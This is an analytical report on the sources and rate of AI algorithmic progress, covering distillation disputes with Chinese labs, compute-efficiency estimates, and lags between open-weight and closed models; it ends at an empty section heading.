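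None of the three companies had answered Anthropic's February statement when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Moonshot responded in July, after Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that it had distilled American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time between the two releases. But Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3's release. That is a short time to train a large model from scratch, though it is long enough to add some distilled data late in training. Xian's reply also doesn't address the February accusation, which concerned older Claude models.

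China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charges as groundless in September and described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-owned *Global Times*. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) also calls distillation a widely accepted technique. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate when a company uses its own models, but objects to the false accounts and the lack of permission. Shen cites several experts who argue that a model's output has no copyright and therefore can't be stolen.

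### How much of the progress distillation explains

Even if the companies distilled Claude, that may not explain their progress. Anthropic claims that their rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. It has an interest in that conclusion because it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips. It based its attributions on network addresses, account details and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, and outsiders can't check most of this. But even perfect records of the traffic would show only how much text the companies collected. To find out what that text contributed, somebody would have to train the same model with and without it.

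The amounts are at least large enough to matter. Epoch AI uses an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, that each exchange contains 10,000 tokens. At that rate, the February counts come to about 1.5 billion tokens for DeepSeek, 34 billion for Moonshot and 130 billion for MiniMax. By comparison, 4 billion tokens turned Qwen into a good reasoning model. The early evidence is therefore much stronger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek, which had alarmed the American industry most.

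Epoch AI estimated the effect from cases in which a developer distilled models openly. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat comparable models while training on a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than their full-size counterparts, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation might make a group's compute several times more effective across a broad range of tasks. This would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it. The true benefit could be smaller, because distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

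Moonshot credits its own inventions for K3's improvement. Huang told Li that the improvement came from the model's architecture, and the company says the changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and criticised the release of K3, partly supported Huang's account when he conceded that distillation could not explain the model's performance. Lambert has also argued that strong reasoning over many kinds of task usually requires a company to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

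Zhipu is a harder case, because it seems to have matched a model that it could not query. As Ruberry mentions, Anthropic warned in September that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability. Yet Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Zhipu did try to distil weaker models from Anthropic and another American company, and it probably combined what it got from them with a good deal of its own training.

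### Secrecy and late publication

Distillation has become more important partly because companies publish less. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training compute and how the company assembled its data. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and that researchers found it harder to get approval to publish. The average score on Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much large developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The index changed its criteria and added companies between those years, so the real decline may have been smaller.

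Companies now hide parts of their products as well. Claude shows users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training another model than the full text. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on extracting Fable's cybersecurity skills because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to models with weaker ones. A company can protect its best model better by offering it only to a few trusted customers, but then it earns less from the model.

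Secrecy probably keeps a leading company ahead for months, judging by GPT-3. Cottier's estimate of six months for an independent discovery is a guess about one model, which owed more to spending than to any hidden technique. A better-hidden idea might keep a company ahead for longer. Even rivals that learn everything on the day of release still have to train a new model, which Epoch AI estimates takes perhaps three months. They also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to do research despite copying.

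Late publication also distorts the record of who knew what. Cottier's Rethink Priorities study estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for about nine. DeepMind had trained Gopher by December 2020 but did not announce it until December 2021. Going by publication dates, DeepMind seemed to be 19 months behind OpenAI, but it had trained a better model than GPT-3 within seven months of the GPT-3 paper.

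## Many small advances or a few large ones

Together, the techniques that developers invent and borrow reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this compute fell by a factor of about 22,000 for language models between 2012 and 2023. Many small advances or a few large ones could produce that total. Fifty-five independent techniques that each cut compute by a factor of 1.2 would be enough, as would four that each cut it by a factor of 12.

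*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that leading companies often find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and once in a while 10x. It takes almost thirteen 1.2x gains, multiplied together, to equal one 10x gain. Whether small or large advances contribute more therefore depends heavily on how rare the large ones are, but Amodei gave no counts.

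### Estimating the rate from published models

Retraining old designs at modern scale is expensive, so researchers usually estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from existing models. They need each model's release date, a measure of its performance and an estimate of its training compute, which companies often keep secret.

The simplest way to measure the rate of progress is to pick a level of performance and track the least training compute that has reached it. If that minimum falls from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP in a year, the rate is 10x per year. Only a few models set the minimum at any one level, so a single comparison can produce an absurd result. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold drop every month would be a rate of 5¹², or about 240 million, per year.

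The 2024 study relied mainly on a formula fitted to hundreds of models. The formula predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, the amount of its training text and its date, and assumes that techniques improve by a fixed percentage each year. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every eight months, or fell about 2.8-fold a year.

The formula also assumes that every group has equally good techniques at any given date, which Ho calls clearly false in his essay for Epoch AI. If the most skilled groups also train the largest models, the fit overestimates the effect of compute, because some of the improvement came from skill. If they train smaller models, the fit underestimates it. Ho accepts Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than Ho's estimate.

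In 2025 Ho and colleagues tried to measure the effect of compute separately. Using the capability scores behind the ECI, on their original scale, they assumed that

capability = k × ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is the effect of compute and b is the quality of the training recipe, including its data. They estimated k from Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Each of these families has four models that share a recipe but differ in compute, and the average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

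This estimate is sensitive to k because k is in the exponent. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4x, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 0.12 and 20x. The rate is higher when k is lower because, if compute did less to raise capability, better recipes must have done more. With uncertainty in the trend also included, the estimate ranges from 1x, which means no progress, to 50x.

By the same figures, better recipes supplied a little over half of the frontier's total rise of 0.55 units a year, and extra training compute supplied the rest. But because k is uncertain, the recipes' share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

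In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found much higher rates. He tracked how the least compute used to reach each of a dozen scores on a benchmark index fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16x a year, and an average weighted by his judgement of the data was nearly 60x. Rates for individual scores ranged from 2x to 30,000x.

Scher measured how quickly developers can match a capability that another developer has already reached. They can copy the leader's methods or distil its model, so this should be faster than progress at the frontier. He included distilled models, which Ho and colleagues left out where they could identify them. He also included reasoning models, which replace some training compute with more compute for each answer.

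| Estimate | What it covers | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, mostly pretraining | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Scher, measured | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 30,000x for single scores |
| Scher, overall judgement | Catching up | 20x | 2x to 200x |
| Ho's own guess in his essay | All training, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

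The range for the 2024 study is wider than the one it first reported, because Ho recalculated it with newer data.

Ho has trouble believing his own guess that efficiency improves 10x a year. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so at that rate DeepSeek's recipe should be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain so large a gain.

### Removing techniques one at a time

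Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find the source of the 22,000x. They started with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and retuned the learning rate. Then they compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

| Newer choice | Older alternative | Gain |
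|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer | Normalising after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67x |
| Rotary embedding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU | GeLU, an older activation function | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm | Ordinary layer normalisation | 1.09x |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05x |

Even multiplied together, these gains come to only about 6x.

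Some changes were too hard to test in such a small model, so Gundlach and colleagues took figures from other papers. They put the gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, at about 2x. Better tokenizers might add about 1.6x and better datasets up to 3x, though they consider both numbers highly uncertain.

The largest change was the move from the LSTM to the Transformer. An LSTM, the usual design for language models before 2017, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. A Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. In these small models, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Multiplying that by the figures for mixture-of-experts, tokenizers and data gives about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

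### Why the separate gains do not multiply

The 7.9x is much less than the 21.7x that Gundlach and colleagues got by multiplying the gains from the individual changes by the gain from moving to an early Transformer. The shortfall comes almost entirely from the smaller changes. Reversing four of them at once (the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule) should have reduced the gain by a factor of 3.55, but reduced it by a factor of only 1.33.

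Redundancy, the obvious explanation for such a shortfall, doesn't fit this experiment, because it would have made the product of the individual gains too low, and the product was too high. If two techniques solve the same problem, a model that loses one still has the other, so removing them one at a time would make both look almost useless.

Multiplying the separate results overstates the combined gain when techniques depend on one another. Suppose that two techniques double a model's efficiency together but do nothing apart. Removing either one halves the efficiency, so multiplying the two results gives 4x instead of 2x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. In their results, moving only the normalisation step back to its old position reduced efficiency by a factor of 1.87, more than reversing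 all four changes together did, apparently because the old components worked fairly well with one another.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the researchers measured the combined gains from lines fitted to many training runs but had no such lines for most of the separate changes. When they used individual runs for the combined change too, the modern Transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the older one, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

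When researchers test new techniques by adding each one to an old baseline, as they do with competing optimizers, the published gains add up to too high a total if the techniques replace one another. Experiments that remove one technique at a time also give too high a total if the techniques need one another. In that case, there is also no single correct way to divide the credit among the groups that found them. If neither of two techniques works without the other, each group could claim the entire gain.

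### A gain that grows with compute

The missing factor of 290 might come from techniques that help large models more than small ones. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They assumed that no model could get its loss below 1.9 on this text, and fitted curves to the part above that:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

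LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute rises because its exponent is larger. Its gain, meaning how many times more compute the LSTM would need to reach the same loss, therefore grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. In the experiments, the gain was 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 and 29x at a loss of 4.4.

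The smaller changes showed almost no such effect. Reversing four of them changed the Transformer's exponent from 0.093 to 0.089. Replacing AdamW with SGD also left the slope about the same.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide their compute between model size and training text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model trains on less text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow about equally, and they trained a model called Chinchilla this way.

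Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the compute budget of a typical notable model in 2023. For that budget, the Kaplan rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, and the Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. By their formula, a developer who followed the Chinchilla rule could match the 50-billion-parameter model's loss with about 27% of the compute, a gain of 3.7x. This gain applies only to developers who had followed the Kaplan rule, and nobody knows how many did.

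Extending all the curves to the 2023 budget gives a total gain of about 3,360x over an LSTM.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer that follows the Kaplan rule | 352x | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7x | 1.9 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and the smaller techniques | 2.6x | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 11.7 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the doublings. Mixture-of-experts accounts for most of the remaining 12%, and the four smaller changes together add less than half a doubling.

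The total gain from algorithmic progress depends heavily on the scale of the training run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a hobbyist can afford, it may be only about 20x, less than the 32x gain from ten years of Moore's law. Small groups have thus seen much slower algorithmic progress than the leading companies, even when both use the same published designs.

### The rate depends on the reference model

A technique whose gain grows with compute can look like a stream of new inventions. Suppose a company trains the same Transformer recipe every year with four times as much compute as the year before, and the recipe's gain over an LSTM grows with the square root of compute. The gain might be 100x in the first year, 200x in the second and 400x in the third, so the company's algorithms would seem to improve twofold every year. If the baseline were instead a slightly worse Transformer whose loss falls with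 compute in the same way, the gain might stay at 2x, and the algorithms would seem not to improve at all.

Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern with realistic numbers. For a series of modern mixture-of-experts models with growing compute, the gain rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not rise relative to ordinary Transformers. Anyone who quotes a rate of algorithmic progress should therefore name the reference model and the amount of compute.

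Byrnes's conclusion that the 2024 estimate is mostly an artefact of its method may go too far. Developers train both small and large models every year, so a statistical fit can in principle detect whether later models beat earlier ones that used the same compute. But compute rises so closely with date in the data that the fit can't separate their effects well.

This problem also affects the Jones law, in which A rises only because researchers discover things. If part of the measured rise came from training an old design with more compute, researchers get credit for progress they didn't make, and estimates of λ/β such as Cunningham and colleagues' are too high. Ho thinks that most models of AI systems speeding up their own research ignore this effect and so overstate what extra research can achieve without extra training compute.

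### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The experiments behind the 3,360x figure were tiny, with final runs that took three days on eight V100s, a processor Nvidia introduced in 2017. The LSTM curve has to extend across about five orders of magnitude to reach the 2023 budget, an extrapolation that Ho's essay calls heroic.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the two exponents by widening and narrowing the gap between them by a quarter, while keeping the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. An earlier version of their paper, which Ho discussed, estimated a gain above 20,000x at 10²³ FLOP, where the current curves would give roughly 7,000x to 8,000x. The two scale-dependent changes supply most of the gain throughout the tested range, so this finding is much more certain than the size of the total gain.

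Tuning could also explain part of the gap in slopes. Developers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, but the researchers found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. One setting can make a large difference. Removing dropout, a standard method of preventing overfitting, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. If better settings at larger sizes would have made the LSTM's curve steeper, the extrapolated 352x is too high.

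Earlier work at least supports the finding that the Transformer was a large step. The researchers' curves give a gain of about 77x at the amounts of compute typical of 2017, and the 2024 study put it at 60x. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a University of Chicago project that estimated a gain of 10x to 50x in large models. The project's own tests found a combined gain of 3.5x from layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention in a model with 165 million parameters. But the project didn't test models of different sizes, and relied on published work to decide which techniques depend on scale.

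The rough match between 3,360x and 22,000x could easily be due to chance, so it is not strong confirmation. At the low end of its range, 1.5x a year, the 2024 estimate would amount to less than 100x over eleven years.

Scale dependence also can't explain all the progress since then. Ho noted in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data seems a more likely cause, as does better post-training, which the experiments left out. By one estimate Ho lists, the first reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from about 10x more pretraining compute, though they cost more to run.

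### The case for data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. As Epoch AI summarises his case, developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages, and now use heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend heavily on this data. Surge AI, one supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025. Millidge also notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's much weaker Llama 2.

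Gundlach and colleagues could hardly have detected such progress. They trained every model on the same collection of web text and measured its loss on more of that text. Better training data might make a model much better at mathematics without improving its predictions of ordinary web pages.

Millidge suggested training old and new designs on old and new data. Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which contains pages that a trained filter picked out as useful. Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of recipe and collection, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly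 easy benchmarks.

At the largest budget, better data gave a compute gain of 12.0x and better model recipes gave 3.7x, so data supplied about two-thirds of the doublings. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the compute gains seem to overlap more than that. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, whereas independent gains would multiply to about 44x. The effects on scores can add even when the compute gains don't multiply, because equal increases in score may require different multiples of compute.

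The benchmarks probably favour data as well. They consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in plain English, which suit a model trained on carefully chosen web pages. Models trained on the Pile, which also includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, though they might have done better on a programming test.

Filtering may also matter less in large models. Junk text takes up a small model's limited capacity, but a large model needs so much text that strict filtering would force its developers to repeat the same pages many times. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger comparison, at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another, although the creators of the newest claimed 10x. Neither study establishes how much companies gain from synthetic text or from material they pay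 experts to write.

The case for data and the case for the Transformer may both be right. Patel and Han's comparison starts in 2019, when GPT-2 already used a Transformer, so it excludes the largest step in Gundlach and colleagues' total. The Transformer may well have been the largest source of gains in predicting text from 2012 to 2023, while better data may have contributed more than better designs to benchmark scores since 2019.

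Byrnes also thinks design has improved slowly since the Transformer. He credits changes to the core learning method, such as mixture-of-experts and newer optimizers, with a less than 10x improvement since 2018, or about 30% a year. He admits he has no experience training language models, and much of his figure is guesswork. But Patel and Han measured a similar rate, 24% a year, for model recipes.

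Byrnes also suggests a possible breakdown of nanochat's 600-fold reduction in the cost of matching GPT-2: 6x from cheaper hardware, 8x from better data, 5x from better learning methods and 2.5x from running the same calculations more efficiently. By that guess, no single source accounts for more than about a third of the halvings in cost.

### What small advances contribute

Many small techniques matter in ways that compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure. RMSNorm saved few operations in Gundlach and colleagues' tests, but such changes can stop a long training run from breaking down. FlashAttention and methods of splitting a model across many chips help without reducing the number of operations. Patel and Han argue that work on models since 2019 was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable.

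If they are right, the 88% share understates the contribution of small advances. The Transformer's gain is 352x at the 2023 budget only because developers could train a model that large, and many modest improvements helped make that possible. The NanoGPT speedrun's 31x shows what small steps can achieve at a fixed model size, but it doesn't measure how much they help make much larger models trainable.

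The Transformer, developed at Google, also drew on work that several other groups had already published, including attention, residual connections (which carry a layer's input past it unchanged) and layer normalisation. It accounts for most of the total progress if it is counted as one invention, but looks more like collective progress if its parts are counted separately. Even so, most of the gain appeared only when one team combined them.

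Byrnes warns that some of the smaller gains get counted twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their peak speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to run. Its engineers bring the figure back to 60%. They could call this a 1.5x gain, but an outsider who has already multiplied the number of chips by their usual efficiency would count the same improvement twice by including it. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's guess of about 4x a year includes gains of this kind. At that rate, seven years of gains would come to 16,000x, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. But Amodei was guessing at the rate in 2025, and thought it had risen a lot since 2020, when his team estimated 1.68x.

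Large advances can be hard to recognise while models are small. Josephson cites multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Google published it in 2019, when most models were too small to benefit much, and developers of larger models later adopted it. Kaplan's rule caused little loss at the sizes he had tested, and finding the mistake took many expensive training runs. The Transformer's advantage was easier to recognise. It was already several times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, according to Gundlach and colleagues' curves, so a small group could have seen that it was better, though not that its advantage would grow to several hundredfold.

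## How far apart the groups stay, and why

Groups that read the same papers, distil one another's models and buy similar chips should get fairly similar results, and on public tests they do. In 2026 the best open-weight models reached a given level of general capability several months after the best closed models, whose developers do not release the trained parameters. The exact lag depends partly on what counts as catching up.

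### Months behind and points behind

The distance between two groups can be measured as a lag in months or as a gap in points between their best scores on the same day. On a graph of scores against dates, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines and the gap is the vertical distance.

Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, open-weight models were on average four months behind the frontier and 8 points behind it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (90% interval 7 to 11 points). These two figures don't seem to match. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points should take almost seven months. Even at 15 points a year, the rate in some other estimates, they should take more than six.

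The mismatch comes mostly from Epoch AI's rule for catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI resamples its benchmark results at random, recalculates every model's score, and repeats this many times. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the repetitions, even if its central estimate is lower. If the rule required its central estimate to be higher than the leader's, the average lag would be six months.

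Leaders also advance in jumps, so it is often unclear when they passed a follower's level. Zhipu released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In Epoch AI's scores from about that time, it scored 152.7, 8.6 points below the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Among earlier leaders, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.4) was the closest above it and came out just under seven months before GLM-5.2. GPT-5 Pro (150.5) was the closest below it and came out a little over eight months before GLM-5.2.

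In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 notes that counting from the model above underestimates the lag and counting from the one below overestimates it. scaling01 recommends fitting a smooth line to each group's scores and comparing the lines, though this can hide a sudden change of trend. A rough version of this method is to divide the 8.6-point gap by 14 points a year, which gives a lag of 7.3 months.

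A jump at the frontier immediately widens the gap in points but doesn't affect the lag in time. When GPT-5.5 Pro raised the frontier by 3.4 points on 23 April 2026, the gap to the open-weight models widened by the same amount that day. The lag is counted from the date the leaders passed the open-weight models' level, which was months earlier, so it grows by one day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

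Whether groups seem to converge also depends on the scale used to compare them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on training stays constant with one whose spending grows exponentially. Both improve, because chips and algorithms get better for everyone. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, their scores must eventually converge. But if one model gets 99% right and the other 99.9%, the first still makes ten times as many errors. A programmer who only wants reliable help with three-hour tasks may stop noticing the difference, while one who wants to hand over ever longer projects will keep noticing it.

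For measures without a ceiling, they prove that, under mild conditions, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is effective compute. Raising C from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ increases log log C by only 0.69. The ECI has no ceiling and rises roughly in proportion to log C, so the gap in points between two groups should stay constant if the ratio of their effective compute stays constant, and grow if that ratio grows.

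### The lags measured so far

The four-month lag of early 2026 is slightly longer than the three-month average that Epoch AI found for January 2023 to October 2025. A one-month difference over five months of data is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because one strong release could reverse it.

The lag between countries looks longer. Epoch AI found that American companies had developed every frontier model since 2023, and that up to December 2025 Chinese models trailed them by seven months on average. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, peaking in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, yet open-weight models overall were only three months behind. This is partly because the comparison by country uses a stricter rule, under which a Chinese model catches up only when it scores within 1 point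 of the American one. Strong American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama series, also shorten the open-weight lag without affecting the Chinese one. By the stricter rule, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was about five months behind when it was released in May 2026.

Several groups have measured the lag in cybersecurity separately. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well on narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. On longer exercises that require working through a simulated network, it only matched Opus 4.5, then seven months old. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 had reached the level that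 the best closed models reached six to seven months earlier. This roughly fits Anthropic's warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos, whose preview version dates from April.

| Comparison | Date of the data | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight and closed, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Chinese and American, ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (4 to 14) |
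| Open-weight and closed, cybersecurity (AISI) | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed, cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, so on its tests the followers were catching up. Epoch AI's October figure comes from different tests, so it can't show whether that continued.

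The lags on specialised tests may be closer to the truth than the four-month average. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks their developers may tune them more aggressively to public ones. Such tuning can bring a model's score level with the leader's without making the model as capable.

### Seventeen leading models in 28 months

The leading model now changes often. GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 leading models, which led for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

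Companies keep the lead for longer than individual models do, because a company's new model can replace its own earlier one. OpenAI led for 194 days in a row from September 2024, first with o1-mini and then with o1. It led again from April to November 2025 with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Some changes in the lead are too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro, for example, replaced GPT-5 with a score half a point higher, well within the margin of error. Epoch AI says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

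Frequent changes in which company has the best model don't prove that the companies are equally good. Suppose company B is always one month behind company A in what it knows how to build. Each releases a model every four months, and B's releases fall halfway between A's. When B releases a model, A's latest is two months old. B is only one month behind, so its new model is better by a month of progress. Two months later A takes the lead back. B leads half the time, even though A could always build a better model.

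### Compute, shared progress and developers' own methods

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the causes of these differences. They collected data on 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. For each model i, with score y_i after a correction for guessing, they fitted

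ln(y_i / (1 − y_i)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C_i) + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. C_i is training compute, δ_t is the effect of the release period, ν_j is the effect of the developer, and ε_i is whatever the other terms don't explain. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

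Dividing any other effect by β, which is 0.789, gives the equivalent change in compute as a power of ten. The last period in the data, from July 2024 to March 2025, has a δ of 0.692 relative to the first, which ended in September 2023. A developer in the first period would therefore have needed 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, times as much compute as one in the last period to reach the same score.

| Term | Size | Share of the variation in scores |
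|---|---|---|
| Training compute | odds rise 2.2x for every 10x | 32% |
| Shared progress | 7.5x | about 7% |
| Developer | up to about 61x over small developers | 14% |
| Individual model | 41x between the 90th and 10th percentiles | 47% |

The shares come from averaging each term's contribution over every order in which it could enter the regression. The 41x figure compares models from the ten main developers, after removing the effects of compute, period and developer. So one company can release two models at about the same time that differ greatly in efficiency. Some of this difference comes from experiments and specialisation, but the same term also includes errors in the compute figures and any change in a developer's skill over time.

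The developer effects vary widely. DeepSeek's is equivalent to 2.3 times the compute of small developers, and Microsoft's to 60.5 times. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly 10 and 9 times, but the data include so few of their models that these estimates are too uncertain to rule out that either had no advantage.

The estimate of shared progress is also odd, because the effect for the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, is 0.702, slightly higher than for the last period. Taken literally, these figures would mean that shared techniques improved almost eightfold and then stopped improving. A change in the mix of models seems a likelier explanation, since the data include hundreds of models that outside developers adapted from other groups' open-weight models.

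### Why compute dominates at the frontier

Compute explains only a third of the differences among all 809 models, but Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to it. Their detailed results give 77% for the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% for the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The change between the two models is easier to interpret than either share. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7 and the developer +0.3. The individual model contributed −1.3, which means GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

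Compute contributed so much because developers added so much of it. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. That is more than 12 doublings, compared with fewer than three from shared progress. Developers' methods also differ in efficiency by large factors, but a company can't multiply its own efficiency by 60 every year, while it can keep buying chips as long as it has the money.

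Compute's rank as the largest contributor is more certain than the size of its contribution. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, so the study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, a later model for which xAI used an unusual amount of compute. If GPT-4.5 used only a tenth of the estimate, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1, and the strange penalty of 1.3 shrinks to 0.5. Mertens and colleagues still found compute dominant when they repeated the analysis without outside estimates, though this also removed several of the strongest models.

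Their figure for β also matters. Among the larger half of the main developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47. With that slope, compute accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5 gained from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, or about 70%. Shared progress in the same group of models comes to about 50x instead of 7.5x. As in Ho and colleagues' estimate from the Llama families, when compute has a weaker effect, much more of the progress is attributed to better recipes.

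The study also leaves out reasoning models, because it had no data on the compute they use while answering. Adding the ten excluded models made frontier progress appear less dependent on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor. The omission matters more now than in early 2025. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, but models without reasoning have improved by only 6.

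### What the developer term may hide

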